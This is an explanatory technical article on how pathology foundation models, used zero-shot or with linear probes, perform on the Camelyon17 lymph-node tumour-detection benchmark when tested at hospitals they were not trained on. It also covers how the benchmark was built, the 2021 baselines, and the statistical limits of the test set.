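# Zero-shot and linear-probe foundation models under hospital shift: the Camelyon17 tumour-detection benchmark

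## Tumour detection on slides, foundation models, and what differs between hospitals

Camelyon17 is a public collection of digitised lymph-node slides from five medical centres in the Netherlands. Researchers use it to test whether a program trained to find breast cancer in slides from some hospitals can also find it in slides from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Such programs often do worse on the new hospital's slides because hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently and see different patients. The resulting change in the images is called domain shift, or hospital shift when it comes from differences between hospitals.

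Many of these programs now build on foundation models, which Wang and Odabachian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, define as models pre-trained at large scale on broad data and later adapted to many tasks. Users can apply some of them to a new task without labelled images, or train one small layer on top. Both approaches take far less work than building a tumour detector from scratch. Camelyon17 has become a common benchmark for measuring how much the broad pre-training helps either approach stay accurate in an unfamiliar hospital.

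### The sentinel lymph node

Breast cancer that spreads often reaches the lymph nodes in the armpit first. To check for this, a surgeon injects a blue dye, a radioactive tracer or both near the tumour and removes the first node or nodes the substance reaches. These sentinel nodes are the most likely to contain cancer cells if any have spread. *The Past, Present, and Future of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy* (Stanczyk, Cheung and Lang, 2026) reports that the sentinel result matches the true state of the armpit nodes in 97% of cases.

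The finding enters the TNM system, which stages a cancer by its tumour, nodes and distant metastases. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, give the survival figures of the time: 99% of patients with localised breast cancer lived five years, against 85% of those with spread to regional nodes and 26% of those with distant spread. Size matters as well as presence. A deposit wider than 2 mm is a macrometastasis. One between 0.2 and 2 mm is a micrometastasis, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, which leave the patient at stage N0. (A count of 200 cells also serves as a dividing line between the two smaller classes.)

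Node status helps doctors choose drug treatment, radiotherapy and the extent of surgery, according to *Lymph Node Findings Following Axillary Lymph Node Dissection*, though it now affects surgery less than it once did. Surgeons used to clear the axilla routinely after a positive sentinel node, which caused lymphoedema, a lasting swelling of the arm, in 13% to 48% of patients. The IBCSG 23-01 trial compared clearance with no further surgery in 934 patients with micrometastases. *De-escalation of axillary surgery in clinically node-negative (cN0) breast cancer* reports ten-year disease-free survival of 74.9% with clearance and 76.8% without. Since 2025 the American Society of Clinical Oncology has also supported skipping the sentinel biopsy for some postmenopausal patients over 50 with low-risk tumours. A program that misses a single micrometastasis therefore does less harm today than it would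 have done between 2006 and 2016, when the Camelyon slides were in clinical use, but missing a macrometastasis can still put a patient in the wrong stage.

Reading the nodes is slow because the pathologist must search a large area of tissue for deposits that can be as small as one cell, on at least three sections from different depths of each sentinel node. Dutch pathologists who find nothing must also examine a section stained for the protein cytokeratin, and even then they miss some metastases.

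### From tissue to patches

A technician soaks the tissue in a fixative, usually 10% formalin. Alcohol baths draw out the water, xylene removes the alcohol, and hot paraffin wax soaks in and sets into a block. A cutting machine called a microtome shaves off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The sections are nearly transparent, so the laboratory stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell pink.

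A scanner then photographs the slide in thousands of small fields, and software stitches them into a whole-slide image. At 0.24 micrometres per pixel, the example Litjens and colleagues use, such an image has about 10 billion pixels. That is too many for a neural network to train on directly, so developers cut the image into small squares called patches or tiles, discard those that show blank glass, and classify each remaining patch separately.

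Ten billion pixels make about 200,000 patches of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, or about 50,000 at half the resolution, where each patch covers roughly a tenth of a millimetre of tissue. At that resolution, a 2 mm metastasis is about eighteen patches wide, while a cluster of isolated tumour cells may fit inside one or two. Diagnosing a whole slide takes a further step that combines the patch results, so a score on single patches does not directly give the rate of missed patients.

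### What differs between hospitals

Colour can drift at almost every stage of this process. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* that excessive time in the fixative can affect how tissue stains, and that dye concentration, acidity, staining time and temperature all alter the result. Pathologists also disagree on the target, with some preferring a darker background and others a clean one with sharp nuclei. Laboratories rarely record the exact settings, so nobody can reliably trace an old slide's colour to its cause.

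Section thickness has been studied less than staining. Laboratories choose their own thickness, from 2 to 5 micrometres. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses between 0.5 and 10 micrometres, using one technician, one microtome, one staining batch and one scanner. Thicker sections looked darker and blurrier. Average nuclear brightness at 2 and at 5 micrometres, both ordinary clinical thicknesses, differed significantly from brightness at 3. Measured nuclear size also increased with thickness up to 4 micrometres. Since large, dark nuclei are among the signs of cancer, changing the microtome setting can produce what looks like a biological difference. The experiment did not test a tumour detector, so it does not show how much error these image changes would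 cause.

Scanners also affect the colour of slide images. Xu and colleagues describe one set of slides that looked pinkish from an Aperio scanner and more purple from a Hamamatsu. Such differences do not necessarily harm a model. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a program that outlines tumours was tested on images from five scanner models, and its average overlap with the reference outlines stayed between 82.9% and 84.6%.

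File compression is probably the weakest technical source of differences between hospitals. Scanning systems usually store slides in formats that discard some detail. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, trained four networks to outline lung tumours on lossless images and then tested them on compressed ones. At a tenth of the original file size, the most robust network had lost about 1.7% of its score. With further compression, performance fell faster, and fastest in the one transformer, the network design that most pathology foundation models use. A single outlining study is weak evidence for how those models would respond. An earlier study, *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, also found little loss on Camelyon16, the predecessor of Camelyon17, until files shrank to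 about 4% of their original size.

Patients also differ between hospitals. A hospital that sees more advanced disease will have tumour cells that look different, however carefully its laboratory copies another's protocol, so the separate causes are hard to disentangle in real data. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell apart 14 soft-tissue tumours and their mimics on slides from one London hospital, then tested them on slides stained by 74 institutions. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 94% to 84% for a classifier built on the foundation model UNI-v2, and from 82% to 47% for an older type of network without pathology pre-training. Both sets were scanned on the same make of scanner, so a change of manufacturer cannot explain the fall. But the patients were different, so the fall combines the effect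 of staining with that of any other differences between the cases.

### A change in appearance and a change in frequency

Two hospitals can produce images that look the same but differ in how often they contain cancer. In *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023) call a change in how images look covariate shift and a change in how common each class is prior shift. Their example of prior shift is a detector of dividing cells that was trained on patches full of them and may perform poorly on normal slides, where dividing cells are rare. They also describe cases where pathologists in two places label the same image differently, and cases where only one class changes in appearance, as when late-stage tumour cells look different from early-stage ones while the surrounding tissue looks the same.

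Prior shift matters for sentinel nodes because the vast majority contain no metastasis. The Camelyon team deliberately over-selected positive slides to include many kinds of metastasis without collecting an enormous number of nodes. Even if a detector handles a new hospital's stain perfectly, it will still be used on slides where tumours are far rarer than in the benchmark.

### Two families of foundation model

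Developers train image-only models on unlabelled patches, a method called self-supervised learning. They crop and recolour a patch to make altered copies, then adjust the network until it computes nearly the same embedding, a vector of numbers representing the image, for each copy. A second term in the training objective keeps the embeddings of different patches spread out, because otherwise a network could score perfectly by returning the same vector for every patch. Recolouring should make the network less sensitive to stain differences between hospitals, since it learns to give pink and purple copies of a patch similar embeddings.

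Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, trained UNI in this way on more than 100 million patches from 100,426 slides. The slides came from two Boston hospitals and a tissue research consortium, so slides from a Dutch centre are new to the model. *Virchow2* (Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name with 632 million parameters, trained on 3.1 million slides from institutions around the world. Its predecessor was trained on 1.5 million slides from a single institution.

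Interpreting a test result requires knowing where the model's pre-training slides came from. When Chen and colleagues tested an earlier model, REMEDIS, on classifying kidney-cancer types, it reached 97.3% balanced accuracy on slides from the public archive that supplied its pre-training images, but 79.0% on slides from elsewhere. UNI, which was not pre-trained on that archive, scored 94.7% and 96.3%. Some of REMEDIS's drop may be ordinary hospital shift, but exposure to test images during pre-training can inflate a model's score even without their labels.

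Image-text models, also called vision-language models, learn from pictures with captions. They follow CLIP, which OpenAI built for general images and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network embeds images and another embeds text. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Pathology versions differ mainly in the image-caption pairs used to train them. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) lists 208,414 pairs for PLIP, from public sources including Twitter, and over 1.17 million for CONCH, from sources including PubMed.

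Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *PathGen-1.6M* that image-caption pairs collected from public sources include blurred journal figures, compressed video frames and social-media posts that remark only on how pretty a slide is. For PathGen-CLIP, they took patches from about 7,300 archived whole-slide images and had language models write, correct and shorten the captions, producing 1.6 million pairs. These images are sharper and closer to what a hospital scanner produces, but the quality of the captions depends on the models that wrote them.

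### Zero-shot use, linear probing and fine-tuning

In zero-shot classification, the user writes a text prompt for each class, such as tumour and normal lymph-node tissue, and the model assigns a patch to the class whose prompt embedding is closest to the patch's own. This needs no labelled images, but the model must handle text, so UNI and Virchow2 cannot do it by themselves. The choice of prompts affects the result. Using better prompts and averaging them together raised CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of everyday photographs by almost five percentage points.

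A linear probe works with both families and leaves the foundation model unchanged. The user computes embeddings for labelled patches and trains a single linear layer on them to separate tumour from normal. The labels usually come from one or a few hospitals, so the layer can learn peculiarities of those hospitals along with the signs of cancer.

Fine-tuning also changes the model's own weights by training it further on labelled images. This gives the model the most room to adapt to the task, but also to the quirks of the training hospitals. Jahanifar and colleagues observe that fine-tuning typically relies on data from where the model will be used, often in large amounts, and a hospital that has just acquired a detector may have no labelled images.

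### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy is the share of patches a model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of tumour patches it flags, and specificity is the share of normal patches it does not flag. The invented counts below show one detector's results on 1,000 patches from each of three hospitals.

| Hospital | Tumour flagged | Tumour missed | Normal unflagged | Normal flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
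|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 450 | 50 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 855 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 89.5% |
| C | 25 | 25 | 855 | 95 | 50% | 90% | 88% |

Hospitals A and B differ only in how common tumour is, with tumour in half of all patches at A and one in twenty at B. Accuracy is higher at B, although the detector performs no better on either class. A flagged patch is also much less likely to contain tumour at B, where 40 of 135 flagged patches do, compared with 400 of 450 at A. At C the tumours also look unfamiliar and the detector misses half of them, yet its accuracy is still higher than at A.

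All three measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a patch, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. If two tumour patches score 0.9 and 0.6 and two normal patches score 0.7 and 0.2, the tumour patch scores higher in three of the four tumour-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss a failure that matters in the clinic. If a new stain lowers every score by 0.3, the AUC stays at 0.75, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags one tumour patch instead of two.

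## How the Camelyon17 benchmark is built and what it measures

The patch version of Camelyon17 scores models by plain accuracy, which is a reasonable summary only because its builders put equal numbers of tumour and normal patches in each test set. A Dutch team collected, scanned and labelled the slides for two public competitions. Researchers led from Stanford University later cut a small part of the slides into patches and decided which hospitals' data a model may learn from.

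### Slides from five centres

The CAMELYON16 competition used 399 slides from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen and University Medical Center Utrecht. CAMELYON17 added 1,000 more, 200 each from those two hospitals, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem and LabPON, a pathology laboratory in Hengelo. The 1,399 slides take up about three terabytes. CAMELYON17 included slides whose only tumour was isolated tumour cells, which CAMELYON16 had left out.

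The slides were digitised on three makes of scanner. Radboud scanned its own slides and those from Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate on a 3DHistech scanner at 0.24 micrometres per pixel. Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner at 0.23, and LabPON used a Philips scanner at 0.25.

*From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status* (Bandi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018) describes the second competition, in which entrants predicted a patient's nodal stage from five slides. The organisers made up these artificial patients by grouping five slides from different people treated at the same centre, so that each hospital would have a similar mix of stages. They scored entrants by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of 37 algorithms reached 0.90, though every team analysed in the paper detected fewer than 40% of the slides with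 only isolated tumour cells.

The training and test slides in that competition both came from all five centres, so a high rank shows little about how an algorithm handles an unfamiliar hospital. Litjens and colleagues were confident that algorithms trained on the collection would generalise well, and noted that anyone could check this by leaving one centre out of training, as the Stanford group later did.

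### Labels and the second stain

Each slide's label gives the largest metastasis on it, or none. The initial labels came from the hospitals' pathology reports. For CAMELYON16, a laboratory technician and a doctoral student then went through every slide and outlined any metastases, and one of two breast pathologists inspected the result. For CAMELYON17, a general pathologist checked all 1,000 slide labels, but the team outlined metastases on only 50 slides, ten from each centre. Another observer or a pathology resident checked the outlines on each slide.

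When the observers were unsure about an H&E slide, they compared it with a neighbouring section stained for cytokeratin, a protein found in epithelial cells. Breast cancer cells come from epithelium, and healthy lymph nodes contain almost no epithelial cells, so small tumour deposits stand out. After the competition entries came in, the organisers rechecked slides where the best algorithms' predictions differed from the labels, and corrected the labels of three of the 1,399 slides.

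Observers did not outline every isolated tumour cell on the 50 slides. Bandi and colleagues call the outlines exhaustive, but the organisers' download page, CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set*, limits that claim to micrometastases and macrometastases. A patch cut from a spot the observers left out is labelled normal even though it shows cancer, so a model that correctly flags it is marked wrong.

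A later re-annotation called CAMELYON+ covers 1,350 of the slides, with corrected labels and outlines of the tumour regions. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (Ahmed and Namira, 2026), which used this release, lists three CAMELYON17 slides whose label changed from macrometastasis to micrometastasis. In that study, 18 of the 174 tumour-bearing slides still had no usable outlines. The patch benchmark uses the original outlines and includes none of these corrections.

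### Cutting 50 slides into patches

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets in which the test data come from different sources than the training data, or from the same sources in different proportions. Camelyon17-WILDS is the one built from tissue slides. It uses only the 50 slides with outlined tumours, because labelling a patch requires knowing where on the slide the tumour lies. All 50 contain cancer. The largest deposit is a macrometastasis on 17 slides, a micrometastasis on 17 and isolated tumour cells on 16. The benchmark therefore has no patches from tumour-free nodes, although most sentinel nodes are tumour-free.

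The benchmark uses each slide at a quarter of its full width and height, where one pixel covers 0.92 to 1 micrometre depending on the scanner. A 96 by 96 pixel patch therefore shows a square of tissue 88 to 96 micrometres wide. Because the slides all shrink by the same factor, a patch from the Philips scanner covers about 18% more tissue than one from the Hamamatsu, and its cells look slightly smaller.

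The label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels, a square about 30 micrometres wide that covers a ninth of the patch. A patch counts as tumour if any pixel in that square falls inside a tumour outline, and as normal if none does and at least 20% of the square is tissue. Koh and colleagues discarded all other patches. A patch labelled normal can still contain tumour outside the central square.

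They moved the window 32 pixels at a time, so the central squares never overlap but neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their image.

This procedure favours large metastases. A round deposit 0.2 mm across, the upper limit for isolated tumour cells, covers about 33 central squares, while one 2 mm across covers about 3,300. Accuracy on the patches therefore mostly reflects how well a model recognises large tumours, and a model could miss every small one with little effect on its score. Ahmed and Namira scored whole slides from held-out centres and found that one classifier built on the foundation model UNI had an AUC of 0.931 for separating all tumour slides from negative ones, but 0.753 when the tumour slides contained only isolated tumour cells.

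Tumour patches are much scarcer than normal ones, so Koh and colleagues kept nearly all of them and randomly sampled an equal number of normal patches for each hospital and split. Because the classes are balanced, guessing scores 50%, which makes accuracy easy to interpret. However, accuracy on balanced data doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise on ordinary slides.

The classes are balanced within a hospital but not within a slide, because a slide with a large tumour supplies far more tumour patches than one with a small deposit. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (Siddique, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) shows this imbalance by regrouping the training hospitals' patches by patient. The three patient groups it set aside had 30,459 normal patches and 9,545 tumour patches, while the 20 groups it used for training had more tumour than normal. A model can exploit this imbalance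 by learning a slide's shade as a clue to the label, but that clue is useless at a new hospital.

### Which hospital stands behind each split

The released patches identify the centres only by number, from 0 to 4. The WILDS code uses centres 0, 3 and 4 for training, centre 1 for validation and centre 2 for testing, and the patch counts that Siddique and colleagues give for each centre match this split. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

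The last column below assumes that the numbers follow the order in which the organisers list the hospitals. That order appears in Academic Torrents' *CAMELYON17*, a repost of the dataset description.

| Split | Centre | Slides | Patches | Probable hospital and scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 3, 4 | 30 | 302,436 | Radboud (3DHistech), Rijnstate (3DHistech), LabPON (Philips) |
| In-distribution validation | 0, 3, 4 | the same 30 | 33,560 | as for training |
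| Validation hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 | Canisius-Wilhelmina (3DHistech) |
| Test hospital | 2 | 10 | 85,054 | Utrecht (Hamamatsu) |

Nobody has confirmed this assumption, and Siddique and colleagues note that no authenticated list links the centre numbers to institutions. In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024) instead describe centres 0, 3 and 4 as sharing one scanner and centres 1 and 2 as each having their own. That would make Utrecht and LabPON the two held-out hospitals, though the paper does not specify which is centre 1 and which is centre 2.

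File sizes support the order in the table. Each archive in the torrent holds five slides, but the archives for centre 4 range from 2.1 to 6.6 gigabytes and those for centre 3 from 8 to 19. Bandi and colleagues say that file size varied greatly with the scanner and the amount of tissue. The gap therefore suggests that centres 3 and 4 used different scanners, though a difference in the amount of tissue could also explain it.

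The test hospital is probably Utrecht, and on either account no training slide came from its scanner. It is unclear which scanner the validation hospital used, and this affects how to interpret the scores. If the validation hospital (centre 1) is Canisius-Wilhelmina, its slides were scanned on the same machine as those of two training hospitals. The validation split would then test a change of staining and patients, and only the test split would add a new scanner.

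CAMELYON16 and PatchCamelyon, the older patch dataset cut from it, use slides from Radboud and Utrecht. If centre 2, the test hospital, is Utrecht, a model trained on either dataset has already been exposed to slides from that hospital.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a network called DenseNet-121 from random starting weights, with no pre-training and no colour changes to the images. They stopped each run at the point where it did best on the validation hospital, and repeated it with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Standard training minimises the average error over all training patches. They compared it with three methods designed to cope with a change of source:

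- CORAL penalises the network when the average and spread of its features differ between hospitals.
- IRM penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs from one hospital to the next.
- Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital currently has the highest error.

The table gives their mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets.

| Tested on | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
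|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) | 95.4 (3.6) |

None of the three methods beat standard training on the test hospital. Group DRO's deficit is within the noise of ten seeds, but CORAL's, at almost eleven points, is more than three standard errors. CORAL and IRM also tied for the best score on the validation hospital, so a developer choosing by validation score would have picked one of the two methods that did worst on the test hospital. All of these figures predate the pathology foundation models.

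Standard training scored 22.9 points lower on the test hospital than on the training hospitals. Hospital shift may not explain all of that loss, because the in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and many of them overlap a training patch. Koh and colleagues chose not to make an in-distribution test set because, they argued, nobody in practice has labels for a random part of a slide but not for the rest.

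Siddique and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing on patient groups that had supplied no training patches. Their small convolutional network, also trained from scratch, had an AUC of 0.978 on unseen groups from the training hospitals, but only 0.735 at centre 1 and 0.766 at centre 2. A large drop therefore remains even when the in-distribution slides are new to the model. At centre 1 the network correctly left 92.6% of normal patches unflagged but caught only 25.3% of tumour patches.

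### Adding one slide from the test hospital

A drop in accuracy could also mean that the test hospital's images are harder for any model, for example because its tumours are less distinct. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set. The slide added around 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test set, to more than 300,000 from the training hospitals. Models trained without the slide reached 71.0% accuracy on the nine remaining test slides, and models trained with it reached 82.9%.

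The gain from such a small addition suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with how this hospital's slides look, rather than from the test images being intrinsically hard. Koh and colleagues think 82.9% probably underestimates what a model could reach at this hospital with more of its data.

The comparison is still rough. The standard deviation over seeds rose from 6.3 to 9.8 points, so some runs gained much more than others. Only one slide was moved, and a slide with a smaller tumour or an unusual stain might have helped less. A hospital using this method would also need a pathologist to outline the tumour on a slide first.

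### Equal scores at home, different scores elsewhere

The ten standard-training runs differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points on the test hospital, twice that on the validation hospital. Part of this difference arises because each run was stopped at its best validation score, which makes the validation scores more similar.

The range of accuracy on the test hospital widens when the models differ in more than their random seed. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the test hospital has ranged from about 50% (chance) to about 95%. In-distribution accuracy is therefore almost useless for predicting which of these models will work at the new hospital.

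One explanation is that a network can fit the training slides in many different ways. It can separate tumour from normal tissue by the shape and crowding of nuclei, by a shade of purple that happens to go with tumour on these 30 slides, or by some mixture. All of these can score 95% at the training hospitals, but shape is more likely than shade to carry over to a new one. The training error doesn't favour the more portable solution, so chance differences between runs can decide which one the network finds. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

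Koh and colleagues concluded that some runs produce good models, but that nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data alone. Entries to the Camelyon17-WILDS leaderboard must therefore average results over ten seeds, while most of the other WILDS datasets require three. The leaderboard has two tracks. One admits only models trained from scratch without colour-specific techniques, so that it compares general learning methods. The other allows pre-training and stain correction, so foundation models belong there.

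Recent studies often use the slides without following the leaderboard's protocol. Siddique and colleagues tested on both centre 1 and centre 2 and used neither to choose models. Tomar and colleagues cut new patches of 270 by 270 pixels at full resolution, and Ahmed and Namira held out each centre in turn and scored whole slides. Scores from these studies are not comparable with leaderboard entries, even when both are reported as Camelyon17 results.

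### Many patches, ten slides

The test set has 85,054 patches, and a simple calculation makes its results look very precise. If a model classifies 70% of them correctly and every patch counts as an independent trial, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. But patches from one slide share a patient, a staining run and often a single tumour, so a model that struggles with one of them is likely to struggle with the others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

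n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of patches, m the number per slide and ρ the correlation between patches from the same slide. At ρ = 0 the patches are independent, and at ρ = 1 a model gets each slide entirely right or entirely wrong. Ten equal slides would have about 8,505 patches each. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the test set is worth about 100 independent patches, and the margin of error grows to about 9 points. Cutting more patches from the same slides would hardly help, since n_eff can never exceed the number of slides divided by ρ. The real slides are also unequal in size, which reduces the effective number further.

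Siddique and colleagues measured the uncertainty in AUC by drawing patient groups at random with replacement and recomputing the AUC 2,000 times. Their convolutional network's AUC of 0.766 at the test hospital had a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.845, so the data do not rule out that it did no better than chance. Their own model, Evidence Field, had an AUC of 0.945, with an interval from 0.905 to 0.963. Comparing two models on the same slides is safer than judging one alone, because a difficult slide tends to affect both. The interval for the difference between these two models ran from 0.108 to 0.432, which excludes zero.

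Even these intervals depend on an approximation. The test hospital's ten slides fall into nine patient groups, but these groups are the artificial patients of the original competition. Each group mixes slides from different people, and one person's slides may be in two groups because some operations produced more than one slide. Canisius-Wilhelmina, for example, supplied 200 slides from 144 operations. The number of women the test slides represent is therefore uncertain, but it is at most ten.

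The standard deviation over seeds shows how much the score would change if the model were retrained. It doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of slides, because all ten runs use the same ten test slides. A different ten from the same hospital could raise or lower all the scores together.

The benchmark also has only one test hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its slides look unusual. They had already restricted WILDS to datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy under distribution shift. The baseline network's 70.3% accuracy therefore probably underestimates how well it would do at a typical new hospital.

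Other choices of hospital give quite different results. Tomar and colleagues trained on one centre at a time and tested on the other four. Without colour augmentation, the accuracy of a network pre-trained on everyday photographs ranged from 53.8% when trained on centre 4 to 72.8% when trained on centre 0. Random colour changes during training raised the scores, but they still ranged from 74.8% to 93.1%.

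Which of the two held-out hospitals is harder also depends on the model. The convolutional network of Siddique and colleagues scored 58.9% at centre 1 and 67.6% at centre 2, the reverse of the order in the 2021 baselines, while their small transformer scored 76.1% and 67.3%. A model's result at centre 2 is therefore a poor guide to its result at centre 1, even though both hospitals are in the same country and dataset.

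## Zero-shot classification: how it works and how it scores across hospitals

A vision-language model used zero-shot has had no labels from any of the five hospitals, so all of them are new to it. The 2021 baseline networks, by contrast, were trained on labels from three hospitals and lost accuracy on one that had supplied none. The zero-shot model's scores can still differ widely between hospitals, and they can also change when the user rewords the prompts.

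### From two prompts to a probability

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran PathGen-CLIP on the patches of Camelyon17-WILDS. They kept the model frozen and gave it two prompts. One was "An H&E image of a tumor patch", and the other had "normal" in place of "tumor". Each patch goes through the same five steps:

1. The image encoder turns the patch into a vector of 512 numbers, and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector of the same length.
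2. The program divides every vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1 and only their directions differ.
3. It multiplies the patch vector by each prompt vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. It multiplies both similarities by the logit scale, a single number that the model learned in pre-training.
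5. A function called softmax turns the two results into probabilities that add up to 1, and the patch gets the label with the higher one.

With s_T for the similarity to the tumour prompt, s_N for the similarity to the normal prompt and α for the logit scale, the probability of tumour is

p(tumour) = exp(α·s_T) / (exp(α·s_T) + exp(α·s_N)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(s_T − s_N)))

Suppose a tumour patch has a similarity of 0.28 to the tumour prompt and 0.25 to the normal prompt. CLIP's training caps the logit scale at 100. At that scale, the lead of 0.03 becomes 3, and the probability of tumour is about 0.95. If another laboratory stains the same tissue differently, the similarities might become 0.262 and 0.260. The scaled lead would then be 0.2 and the probability about 0.55. The label would still be correct, but a slightly larger change would have reversed it.

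The correct description normally scores only slightly higher than the wrong one. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared PathGen-CLIP's embeddings of whole CAMELYON16 slides with descriptions of normal and cancerous lymph nodes. The average similarity to the correct description was 0.289, and the average lead over the wrong one was 0.0047. When similarities are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, that lead gives the correct class a probability of about 0.62.

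The right-hand form of the equation depends only on the difference between the similarities, so a stain that raises both by 0.02 doesn't change the prediction. The logit scale doesn't affect the label or the AUC, because multiplying all the differences by the same positive number preserves their signs and order. It only determines how far the probabilities spread from 0.5. The model learned the scale while matching captions to images, so a zero-shot probability of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of such patches contain tumour.

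The lead can be written as a single dot product, z · w, where z is the patch vector and w is the tumour prompt's vector minus the normal prompt's vector. Zero-shot classification is therefore a linear classifier, like a linear probe, but its weights come from the text encoder and its threshold is fixed at zero, with neither adjusted to the slides in question.

### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

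The table below shows the leads of eight invented patches, four with tumour and four without, in thousandths of a similarity unit. The classifier labels a patch as tumour if its lead is above zero.

| Hospital | Leads of tumour patches | Leads of normal patches | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | +40, +30, +20, +10 | −10, −20, −30, −40 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Shifted | +15, +5, −5, −15 | −35, −45, −55, −65 | 75% | 1.00 |
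| Overlapping | +30, +20, +5, −10 | +10, −5, −20, −30 | 75% | 0.81 |

At the shifted hospital, every lead is 25 thousandths lower than at the home hospital. The detector misses two tumour patches, but every tumour patch still ranks above every normal one, so the AUC doesn't change. Lowering the threshold to −25 thousandths would restore perfect accuracy. The overlapping hospital has the same accuracy as the shifted one, but some normal patches rank above tumour patches, and no threshold classifies more than six of the eight patches correctly.

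A hospital can correct a uniform shift in scores only if it knows where to set the new threshold. On the benchmark, the median score is a reasonable cut-off because half of the patches contain tumour. On ordinary slides the share of tumour is unknown, and estimating it takes labelled patches, which zero-shot users want to avoid needing.

Uniform shifts are likely with this method. A patch vector can be split into m, the average of all patch vectors at a hospital, and d, the patch's own departure from that average. The lead then becomes

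z · w = m · w + d · w

Only d · w can separate tumour from normal, because m · w is the same for every patch at the hospital. Patches of stained tissue look much alike compared with the range of images and captions a model has learned from, so m is large and d is small. If the prompts make m · w larger than the differences between patches, the classifier gives every patch the same label. A new stain changes m, which shifts every score at once. Rewording a prompt changes w, which shifts every score and can also reorder the patches.

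A shift in scores leaves AUC unchanged only if it is the same for every patch in the calculation. For example, one slide might have a tumour patch scoring −10 and a normal patch scoring −30, while a slide stained on another day has a tumour patch scoring +30 and a normal patch scoring +10. The ranking within each slide is perfect, but the AUC across all four patches is 0.75 because the second slide's normal patch scores higher than the first slide's tumour patch. A falling AUC at a new hospital can therefore mean that the model no longer separates tumour from normal tissue there, or that its scores drift from slide to slide.

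### PathGen-CLIP hospital by hospital

Guan and Zhou's reference set was the 33,560 in-distribution validation patches from the three WILDS training hospitals, half of them tumour. They used these patches to represent the setting where the model is known to work, because developers of commercial products rarely release their training data. They then drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, also half tumour, from each of the other two hospitals and compared each batch's AUC with the AUC on the whole reference set.

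The AUC was 0.23 to 0.25 lower in all 20 batches at one hospital and about 0.03 to 0.06 higher in all 20 at the other. On the reference patches, the model gave most normal patches a tumour probability near 0 and most tumour patches one near 1. At the hospital where the AUC was lower, the probabilities for both groups clustered around 0.5 and overlapped, while at the other hospital they stayed separate.

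These changes also put upper limits on the absolute scores. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a rise of 0.06 means the reference AUC was at most about 0.94, and the hospital with the drop scored at most about 0.71. Siddique and colleagues' small convolutional network, trained from scratch on the other hospitals' patches, had an AUC of 0.735 there. Pre-training on 1.6 million image-caption pairs therefore gave no advantage over it at this hospital.

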